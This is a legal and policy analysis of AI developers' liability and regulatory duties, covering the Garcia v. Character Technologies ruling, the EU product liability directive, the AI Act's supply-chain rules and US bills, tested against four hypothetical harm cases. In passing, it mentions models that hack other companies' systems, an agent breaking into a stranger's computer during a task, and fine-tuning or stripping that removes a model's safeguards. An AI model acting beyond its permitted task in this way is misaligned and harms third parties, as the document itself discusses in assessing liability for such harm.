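His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on the language model LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to the model's text. The founders left that November to start their own company. According to the complaint, they had invented and first built the model behind the app while at Google.

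In May 2023 Character Technologies began using Google's cloud service, which supplied the specialised chips its model needed. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

#### Why the component claim survived

Google argued that the app contained none of its proprietary parts and that Google had not substantially participated in integrating any. Conway applied a Florida test based on section 5. She agreed that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology like LaMDA's that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, and Conway found this sufficient to allege that Google had supplied a component.

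Conway relied on the cloud partnership for substantial participation. The complaint alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which working with a car maker on the design of its seats was not enough to make a supplier a substantial participant. The alleged defect was the human-like manner of the model built into the app, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

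The chips are a weak basis for this part of the ruling. Supplying chips, like supplying electricity, does not give the supplier a say in how the app's characters talk. Under the comments on section 5, technical services do not by themselves amount to substantial participation. The allegation that Google contributed the underlying technology would have been a better starting point, though Garcia would still have needed evidence that Google took part in building it into the app.

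Google denied the allegation. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, since American courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. She allowed the claims only so far as they arose from the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its Characters' human mannerisms, and not from the ideas it expressed. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objected that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves expression. His objection is especially strong for a language model, because the developer's training shapes both its manner and its words. But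 if every design choice counted as expression, it would be hard to hold anyone liable for a dangerous chatbot.

#### Why the aiding claim survived

Under Florida law, aiding a wrong requires actual knowledge of it, not just negligence or recklessness. Conway held that Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA made it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Google argued that nobody can aid a strict product liability violation, because that violation requires no knowledge. Conway disagreed. Garcia could still try to prove that Google knew of the defect, even though she did not need to prove that Character Technologies did.

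On the question of substantial assistance, Conway distinguished *Taamneh*, in which the social media companies had served ISIS supporters on the same terms as everyone else. The complaint alleged that Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. By that reasoning, a developer that negotiates a special arrangement with a large customer seems more exposed to a claim of substantial assistance than one that sells the same hosted model to anyone with a credit card.

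Goldman pointed out that Google or Character Technologies might have dealt with the 2021 concerns before the app reached Sewell, and evidence of that could have undermined the finding on knowledge. The complaint also does not explain how knowing that LaMDA carried risks amounts to knowing that a later app from another company was defective.

#### What the ruling did not prove

A motion to dismiss is a request to throw out a claim before anyone has tested the evidence. The judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and asks whether they could support the claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether Google had supplied the model, whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Sewell's death. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Google could later have asked for summary judgment, which ends a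 claim if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

The order is narrower than Goldman feared. Goldman thought it could make any developer that let others build on its model strictly liable for whatever they made. Developers might respond by offering only their own apps, which would leave the largest companies with even more of the market. But the order excludes technology that Google merely made public, and it rests on an unusually close relationship that included shared engineers, an investment and custom services. A developer that fine-tunes its model for a large customer and helps design that customer's app still has good reason to take the ruling seriously.

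In January 2026, before any jury heard *Garcia*, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Conway dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. Other judges can adopt her reasoning, but a federal trial court's order does not bind them.

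### Europe's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon make European law clearer about software. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the start one day earlier. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a model that gets a substantial update after the start date can count as a new product.

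The directive makes software a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. In Europe, that ends Character Technologies' argument that its app is a service. The directive's preamble counts AI systems as software and their providers as manufacturers. A model inside an app can also be a component, which the directive defines as any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone builds into a product or connects to it.

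A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, and the preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", including the foreseeable behaviour of children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes, so a developer cannot defend itself simply by saying that nobody told the model to do what it did.

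Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes did not make the newspaper defective. A developer might say that its chatbot's bad advice is also information. An injured user could answer that the software produced the advice by running, and the preamble refers to damage that software can cause "through its execution". Courts will have to decide, but the user's argument seems stronger, because the model calculates an answer for one person, while a newspaper column is the same for every reader.

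#### Components and control

The maker of a defective component is liable if the component makes the finished product defective and was integrated "within the manufacturer's control", meaning the control of the finished product's maker. An integrator that builds its app on a model meets this condition because it integrates the model itself. Merely letting users connect a model of their own choice would not meet it. Even then, the preamble would let an injured user claim compensation from the model's developer, because the model is a product in its own right.

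Control also affects how long a company remains responsible. Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update within their control. A company keeps control for as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else. The developer of a hosted model can change it at any time, so it is responsible for an update that causes new errors, even if the original version was sound. The developer of an open-weights model may publish a better version but cannot install it on anyone's computer, so it has a stronger argument that it has lost control.

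An integrator may also take over some of the developer's responsibility by changing the model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. It can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part it did not change. A firm that retrains an open-weight model to give medical advice could not easily blame the original developer for that advice.

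The component maker's main defence is that the fault lay in the design of the finished product, or in the instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The component maker has to prove this. In America, by contrast, the injured person has to prove that the component was defective or that its maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product.

When several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A company that pays can then seek a share from the others under national law. A small software company that makes a component can have the integrator agree in advance not to seek that share. No company can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

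Under the directive, a person can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, though other laws may. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, argues for a new attempt and discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

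#### Proving a defect nobody can see

An injured user rarely knows how a model works. Under the directive, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the user suffered. Those requirements could include some duties under the AI Act.

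The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The injured person must then show only that the defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Under the preamble, the person does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Retention rules could matter a great deal in such cases, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has. A developer that deleted a conversation after 30 days, or never stored it under a zero-retention agreement, may have nothing to disclose, and on a plain reading it has not withheld anything. Someone hurt by an app would therefore be wise to save the conversation. The developer may also have lost the best evidence that its model answered correctly.

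#### Free software and open weights

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An integrator who builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the original author is not.

Models with open weights do not automatically qualify for the exemption. The preamble describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, change and pass on. A company may publish a model's weights without the training code and data, or attach licence conditions. Releasing a model for free does not guarantee the exemption either, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for other researchers has a much stronger claim to the exemption than a company that gives one away to attract customers to its paid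 cloud service, a situation the directive does not specifically mention.

### One medical app under both laws

Suppose a small firm sells an app that tells parents how much fever medicine to give a child. A parent photographs the bottle and enters the child's weight, and a hosted model works out the dose. The app recommends ten times the right amount, and the child suffers liver damage. Who is liable depends on why the app was wrong.

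In the first version, the model reads "2.5" on a clear photograph as "25". The developer's tests had found this error, and a known change in training would have prevented it. Because the model itself is defective, an American court could hold the developer liable under section 5 if it accepted the model as a product. The firm would be liable for the finished app. Under the EU directive, the child's family could also claim from both. If the damages were €400,000 and the firm had only €50,000 left, the family could still collect all of it from the developer, which might then recover very little from the firm. In America, the developer's share of the damages would depend on state law.

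In the second version, the model reads the label correctly, but the firm's retrieval software gives it the dosing table for adults. Like the furnace maker, the developer supplied a component that worked, and someone else made the mistake, so it should not be liable in America. In Europe it could argue that the model was not defective, or use the defence that the fault lay in the app's design. It would probably need the stored request to prove that the model had received the wrong table.

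In the third, harder version, the developer's engineers spent months helping the firm design the app and advised it to remove a calculator that checked every dose. The model makes occasional mistakes, as any current model might, and without the calculator one of them reaches the parent. Under American law the developer would be liable, because it substantially participated in an integration that made the app dangerous. The EU directive has no equivalent rule, so the family would have to show that the model itself was defective, or that the developer had done enough to count as a manufacturer of the whole app. The defence about the finished product's design might even help a developer that had shaped that design, though a court could well refuse to let it benefit from its own bad advice.

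| Cause of the overdose | Developer under section 5 | Developer under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a clear label | Liable if the court treats the model as a defective product | Liable, and the family can claim the full sum from it |
| The firm's software supplies the wrong dosing table | Not liable | Not liable if it proves the fault lay in the app's design |
| The developer helped design an app without a dose check | Liable for substantial participation | Unclear unless the model was itself defective or the developer counts as the app's manufacturer |

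A usage policy that banned medical advice would give the developer only limited protection. In Europe, a contract with the firm cannot limit the family's rights. The ban could still be evidence that the developer had not presented its model as safe for dosing, but it would carry little weight if the developer had advertised the model's medical knowledge or knew that many customers ignored the ban. In America, a specific warning to the firm about misread decimals might defeat a claim that the developer had failed to warn the parents, but not a claim that it should have trained the model differently.

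### An uneven start

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 EU countries must have in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

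The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, and it applies to apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria consulted on its draft until 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the EU deadline (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The delay could affect people who get hurt because, in general, nobody can sue a private company directly under an EU directive that their country has failed to put into law. A German family harmed by the medical app in January could use the new presumptions, but an Austrian family harmed by the same app that month might have to rely on the old national rules, which the courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

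National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. The directive lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may limit or remove this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. This could matter for language models, whose developers often discover a weakness only after millions of people have used them. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden propose wording that would make it easier to invoke the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, and that the courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

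## What do AI laws require a developer to tell integrators and to check?

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires companies along the supply chain to document what they provide, and requires some of them to test it. These duties apply whether or not anyone is hurt, whereas product liability gives an injured person a claim only after the harm has happened.

The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems built on them. It calls the developer the "provider" of a model and usually treats the integrator as the "provider" of a system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission,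 the EU's executive, supervises the developers of such models through its AI Office.

### What a developer must write down and test

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a developer has to prepare two sets of documents. The AI Office can ask for the first, which covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The second is for integrators, and the European Commission explains in an FAQ that developers must offer it without waiting for a request. This second set covers the model's intended tasks, the usage policy, the inputs and outputs the model can handle, how to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of the training data.

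Annex XII lists what integrators must receive, but it does not expressly mention test results. The developer must still tell integrators enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but it might try to meet this requirement with a page of general warnings. The firm behind the suspect-ranking tool would learn the maximum length of police file the model can read at once, but it might not learn how often the model confuses two people with the same name, even if the developer had measured this.

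Developers of the most powerful models must do more. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", broadly a risk of serious harm across the EU, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, its developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These risks can come from how people use a model, so the developer must consider what integrators build, but it does not have to inspect each product. An error that causes wrongful arrests might be a systemic risk if it occurred in hundreds of police tools, but a single wrongful arrest is not.

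A developer can skip both sets of documents if it releases the model under a genuinely free licence, publishes the weights and makes no money from the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer of a very large open-weight model must therefore write documents for integrators who may never contact it.

A developer outside the EU can avoid all these duties by clearly ruling out any use of its model on the EU market. If an integrator builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission considers the integrator to be the model's provider. The integrator, even if it is a two-person firm, could then have to give the AI Office documents about training it had no part in.

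### When changing a model makes someone its provider

An integrator can also become a model's provider by changing the model. The Commission asks whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working measure, it treats a company as the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

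Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is then

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the weights file) and each token (a short piece of text). A model with 200 billion parameters would therefore reach 3 × 10²⁵ operations after about 25 trillion tokens. If an integrator fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of police reports, that would take

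6 × 200 billion × 100 million = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations,

or about one 80,000th of the threshold. To cross it, the integrator would need more than 8 trillion tokens.

The firm that built the suspect-ranking tool never changed the model's weights, so its training total is zero, and it would still be zero if the tool ranked every adult in the country. A builder that only prompts a model cannot cross this threshold, however harmful its system is.

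Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. A short fine-tuning run can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests while using a tiny fraction of the threshold computing power. The guidelines are not binding and the one-third figure is only "indicative", so the Commission could still find that such a run had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only above one third. It accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold today, and says it chose the measure mainly with the future in mind.

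Developers often keep their training figures secret. An integrator that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must use a fixed threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example above, this would cut the integrator's threshold to a third of what it would be if the figure were known.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

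### When a system gets a riskier purpose

For most integrators, the rules on systems matter more. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring people for credit and some kinds of police work. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it and design it so people can oversee it.

Article 25 determines who that provider is when a system changes hands. Suppose a police force buys a general chat assistant to translate letters and then sets it up to profile suspects. This gives the assistant a high-risk purpose, so the force becomes its legal provider, and the company that sold it stops being the provider of that particular system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current wording, which still requires the original company to hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and "failure modes", and give the new provider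 access for testing.

The original company owes none of this help if it "clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a company that means the ban and closes the accounts of customers who ignore it. But a company could also put the ban in its terms, let its sales staff seek police forces as customers, and then refuse to explain the system's weaknesses to them. It is untested whether regulators would accept such a ban as clear.

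The firm behind the suspect-ranking tool, by contrast, built its own system from a bare model, so it was the system's provider from the start and the developer is its supplier. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will give, so that the firm can meet its own duties. The firm could use that agreement to ask for the test results that Annex XII leaves out, though a small customer may have little bargaining power.

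The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, strengthened this part of the Act. It added AI models by name to the supplies that need a written agreement, and it made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights probably could not sign an agreement with everyone who does so.

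CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. The AI Office generally supervises both the model and the system if the same company makes them. If different companies make them, a national authority usually supervises the system and has to get the model developer's documents through the AI Office.

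### What applies now

The duties on developers in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including all of Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published one of the standards for high-risk systems.

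| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model for integrators and the AI Office | Developer | Now, but by 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Now, with the same extra time for older models |
| Test and document a system for a listed high-risk use, such as hiring or policing | Usually the integrator | From 2 December 2027 |
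| Test and document AI that is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Usually the product's maker | From 2 August 2028 |
| Agree in writing what help the supplier will give | Integrator and developer | From the same two dates, depending on the system |

The developer in the burglary case must already describe its model to the software firm, but the Act does not yet require the firm to test its name matching. The firm may not have to do so even when the rules start, because a high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a hiring tool for private employers could stay exempt indefinitely. Developers regularly retire old versions of their models, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the model inside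 a tool counts as a significant change.

The European Commission had promised to explain how the duties fit together. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) lists responsibilities along the value chain among the topics for planned guidelines. The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July, but it does not appear to have published the value-chain guidelines by early December 2026.

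### The military exclusion

The largest gap in the Act is Article 2's deliberate exclusion of AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. A company that builds a target-ranking tool for a European army therefore has none of the duties of a high-risk provider, and the Act does not require its model supplier to agree to help with those duties.

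The exclusion depends on the word "exclusively", so if the company also sold the tool to police forces, the Act would cover the police version. The exclusion also refers to systems, not models, so a developer that sells the same model to banks and armies must still document it and, if it is powerful enough, assess its systemic risks. An army's integrator might find those documents useful, but they describe a general product and would contain little about how the model ranks buildings.

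EU AI law exempts armies because the EU's treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and because other international law already governs the use of force. But that international law requires states, not developers, to review weapons. So a developer that fine-tunes a model for one army has no duty under either body of law to check how the result will be used.

### A stricter rule for one kind of harm

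Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers "nudification" apps designed for this purpose. It also covers a system with another purpose if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", the system can produce it without significant modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse.

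A provider can break the ban by foreseeably contributing to the making of the images, even if it doesn't know about any particular user or want anyone to make them. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

A provider can be expected to take measures such as removing material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. According to the regulation's preamble, which measures are reasonable depends on how the provider releases the system. A company that keeps control of its system by offering it through a website could be expected to follow up on reported misuse, but one that has published its software cannot correct the copies people already have.

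The ban covers systems, so it does not directly apply to a developer that supplies only a model. But many developers also sell their own chat or image apps, which are systems.

The same approach would be much harder to apply to surveillance, because a filter can detect a forbidden image from the image itself but cannot detect from an ordinary summary that someone is using it unlawfully.

### State laws in America

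The United States has no general federal law on what developers of powerful models must check, but several states have acted. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports.

These laws require developers to do little about downstream use. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. They do not have to check whether integrators follow those restrictions. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar.

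The harms that count are also very large. California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. If a companion app contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes, no single incident would reach that level. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the RAISE Act has the same single-incident condition, but that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, leaves it out.

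California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to that harm. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer need not treat lawful military use of its model as a catastrophic risk.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stronger bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators then focused more on transparency and less on liability. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

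### The federal bills

Congress is now considering much more demanding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before use, including internal use.

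The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would help people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. If a model working as an agent broke into a stranger's computer while doing an ordinary task for a customer, the stranger could hold the developer responsible. One of the sponsors, the Democrat Sara Jacobs, had such cases in mind. She complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems".

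It would probably not help the man in the burglary case, because the police, not the model, took the action against him. Misuse is harder to classify. If a fraudster tells a model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the fraudster intwends the theft but the developer does not. If the developer's intention matters, the developer could be liable for almost every crime committed with its model. If the user's intention matters, the rule would cover accidents and leave misuse to the law on aiding and abetting. Congress would need to specify whose intention matters.

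Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier draft by Senate negotiators, from September, would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models.

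### Should these duties fall on developers?

The best argument for putting duties on developers is that they have information nobody else has. An integrator can test a hosted model's answers but cannot inspect its training data or the results of the developer's private tests. A thousand integrators would also waste effort by searching separately for a weakness the developer has already found. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argues that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show they have "done their homework" before releasing them widely.

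Developers can reply that they cannot assess a product they have never seen. If they had to check every use in advance, they might serve only large customers whose products they could afford to examine. Small integrators would then lose access or switch to open-weight models.

That objection to a duty to approve every product is strong, but it applies only weakly to a duty to disclose. Telling an integrator about a known error takes the developer little effort and doesn't require it to predict how anyone will use the model. The main drawback for the developer is commercial, since rivals and journalists may also read the list of errors. The EU protects trade secrets when a company has to help a new provider, but a developer could stretch that protection to cover embarrassing test results.

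A developer can meet a duty to disclose without changing anything for the people affected. The software firm might receive 80 pages about the model, file them and never test the name matching. The EU's law also makes the firm responsible for testing its system, but the EU has postponed that duty until December 2027. Under California's law, developers must publish their models' intended uses and restrictions, but integrators don't have to read them or test their own systems.

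## Do the tests give the same answer to the same cases?

They rarely do. In each of the four cases below, a US developer's general-purpose model played some part in hurting people.

- **Targeting platform.** A contractor builds the model into software that ranks buildings as possible targets for a European army. The software runs on the army's closed network, where the developer can see nothing. Officers who trust the ranking unlawfully bomb a family home.
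- **Companion app.** An American start-up rents the model and sells an app in the United States and Europe. The developer's engineers help to write the system prompt and shape the characters' manner. A 15-year-old comes to depend on one of the characters and injures himself.
- **Surveillance tool.** A programmer for a foreign security agency uses the hosted model only to debug code. The finished tool relies on another company's model to find people who organise protests, and the police detain them.
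- **Abusive-image app.** A firm downloads the open weights of the developer's image model, strips out the safeguards and sells an app that turns photographs of real people into sexual images.

### What each test measures

| Test | What it measures | Who has the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | The item's function in warfare | The state that develops, buys or fields it | Before use, and again after a significant change |
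| Export control | What the maker designed the item for, or what the exporter knows about its use | The exporter | Before the item leaves the country |
| Aiding a wrongdoer | The helper's knowledge or intention, and how much it helped | The helper, whether a company or a person | After the wrong |
| Component liability | A defect in the component or, in America, the supplier's part in designing the finished product | The component's supplier | After the injury |
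| EU AI Act | The role a company has in making or changing a model or system | The developer for the model, usually the integrator for the system | Before and during use |

The same fact can be decisive under one test and irrelevant under another. Suppose a customer emails the developer that it will use the model to aim artillery. The developer would then need a licence to export the model to some countries, and the email could later help to prove aiding. But the email would not make the model defective or change the developer's role under the AI Act. If the model misreads a decimal point and a child gets the wrong dose of medicine, the developer may be liable even if nobody at the company knew of the error, but the error doesn't affect whether the developer needs an export licence.

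A developer's duties in advance mostly concern where the model goes and what tests and documents come with it. The army's lawyers or, under the AI Act, usually the integrator must judge whether a particular use would be lawful or safe.

### Likely answers for the developer

In the table below, "settled" means the wording of a rule or a binding ruling answers the question. "Arguable" means both sides have serious arguments, and "untested" means a rule might apply but no ruling discussed so far deals with similar facts.

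| Test | Targeting platform | Companion app | Surveillance tool | Abusive-image app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | No duty on the developer (settled), but the army may have to review the platform (arguable) | Does not apply (settled) | Does not apply to ordinary policing (settled) | Does not apply (settled) |
| Export control | Probably no licence for an unmodified model (untested) | No licence for a domestic customer (settled) | Probably no licence for hosted access (arguable) | No licence for published weights (settled) |
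| Aiding a wrongdoer | Liable only if it knew of crimes and kept helping (untested) | Liable if it knew the app was dangerous (arguable) | Not liable if it closes the account on discovering the tool (settled) | Probably not liable for publishing (untested) |
| Component liability | Liable only if the model itself is defective (untested) | Liable if it helped to make the app defective (arguable) | Not liable, because the tool works as its builder intended (settled) | Depends partly on how easily the safeguards come off (untested) |
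| EU AI Act | Duties for the model, none for the platform (settled) | Must give the start-up documents but need not check the app (settled) | No duty concerning the tool (settled) | The ban binds the app's seller (settled) and might bind a developer that also publishes a ready-to-use program (untested) |

#### The targeting platform

Targeting is the use most likely to kill people, but no test clearly requires the developer to check anything about it. Export law seems intended for this case, but a general-purpose model should fall outside its design test.

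Aiding is harder to predict. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* explains that criminal participation in international law broadly covers people who facilitate a crime as well as those who carry it out. But a helper must at least know of the crime, and the closed network keeps that knowledge from the developer's staff. If newspapers then reported a series of unlawful strikes chosen with the software, and the developer sent the army an improved version anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the new version was fresh help, knowingly given. The developer's executives might reply that they had not learned enough from stories based on unnamed sources.

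*Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law*, an opinion article in The Wire, suggests another route through the United Nations' articles on state responsibility. These cover knowingly helping another state to break international law, and the help need only contribute significantly to the wrong. The article argues that a model could meet that threshold because armies now plan with so much data. But because those rules bind states, they might make a government answerable for help it gave, while a private developer would not be liable under them.

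#### The companion app

The developer faces the greatest legal risk over the companion app, even though it had no duty to check the app before release. Its engineers helped design the app, so an American court could hold the developer liable even if the model worked properly. The developer's duties under the AI Act concern the model, and *The Conscience Fallacy* criticises such rules because they "stop at the model's edge". Here the danger came from the combination of the model's manner, the start-up's prompt and the engineers' advice.

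More American rulings may follow. Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* describes a criminal investigation of OpenAI by Florida's attorney general, who has also brought the first lawsuit by a US state against the company and its chief executive. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to a California case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, as a test of how existing law applies to AI suppliers. But OpenAI sells its own chatbot, so it is often developer, integrator and deployer at once. A ruling against it could leave open whether a developer is responsible when its model is used in someone else's app.

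Criminal charges over the companion app would be much harder to prove than a civil claim. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two American prosecutions. Staff at the classified ads site Backpage rewrote prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason, so it doesn't settle the law, though the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove intent.

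According to Just Security, the companies differed in how detailed their help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether they had built their business around crime. The companion app's engineers gave detailed help, but to a lawful start-up that wanted ordinary users. Their help might be enough for a civil claim over a defective product, but it is weak evidence of criminal intent.

#### The surveillance tool

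The developer is not responsible for the surveillance tool under any of the tests. The programmer got the same debugging help as any other customer, much as the pharmacies got the same deliveries. Even if the repaired code could be called a component, it was not defective, because it did what its builder wanted. The EU's product liability directive also does not cover detention without physical or psychological injury.

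The company whose model analyses the posts contributes far more to the tool. But if it has published the model's weights, it is no more likely to be liable, because it probably doesn't know that the tool exists and it needed no export licence to publish them.

If the model only debugged the code, this gap is probably not worth closing. Another model or a competent programmer could have fixed the same bug, and a rule that made the developer responsible would threaten every company that sells programming tools. The agency is plainly responsible, and the detained people's main difficulty is that they cannot easily sue it. The case against the developer becomes much stronger if the developer's investigators work out what the code is for and leave the account open, although American courts have not settled whether that would be enough to make the developer liable.

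#### The abusive-image app

The EU now bans the abusive-image app, but the ban covers systems, and the developer supplied only weights. An aiding claim would depend on what the developer knew or intended when it published the model, perhaps before the firm existed. In August 2025, a senior official at the US Department of Justice said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but Just Security expects prosecutors to take a similar view of AI. His remarks describe how prosecutors choose their cases, and a later administration could change that.

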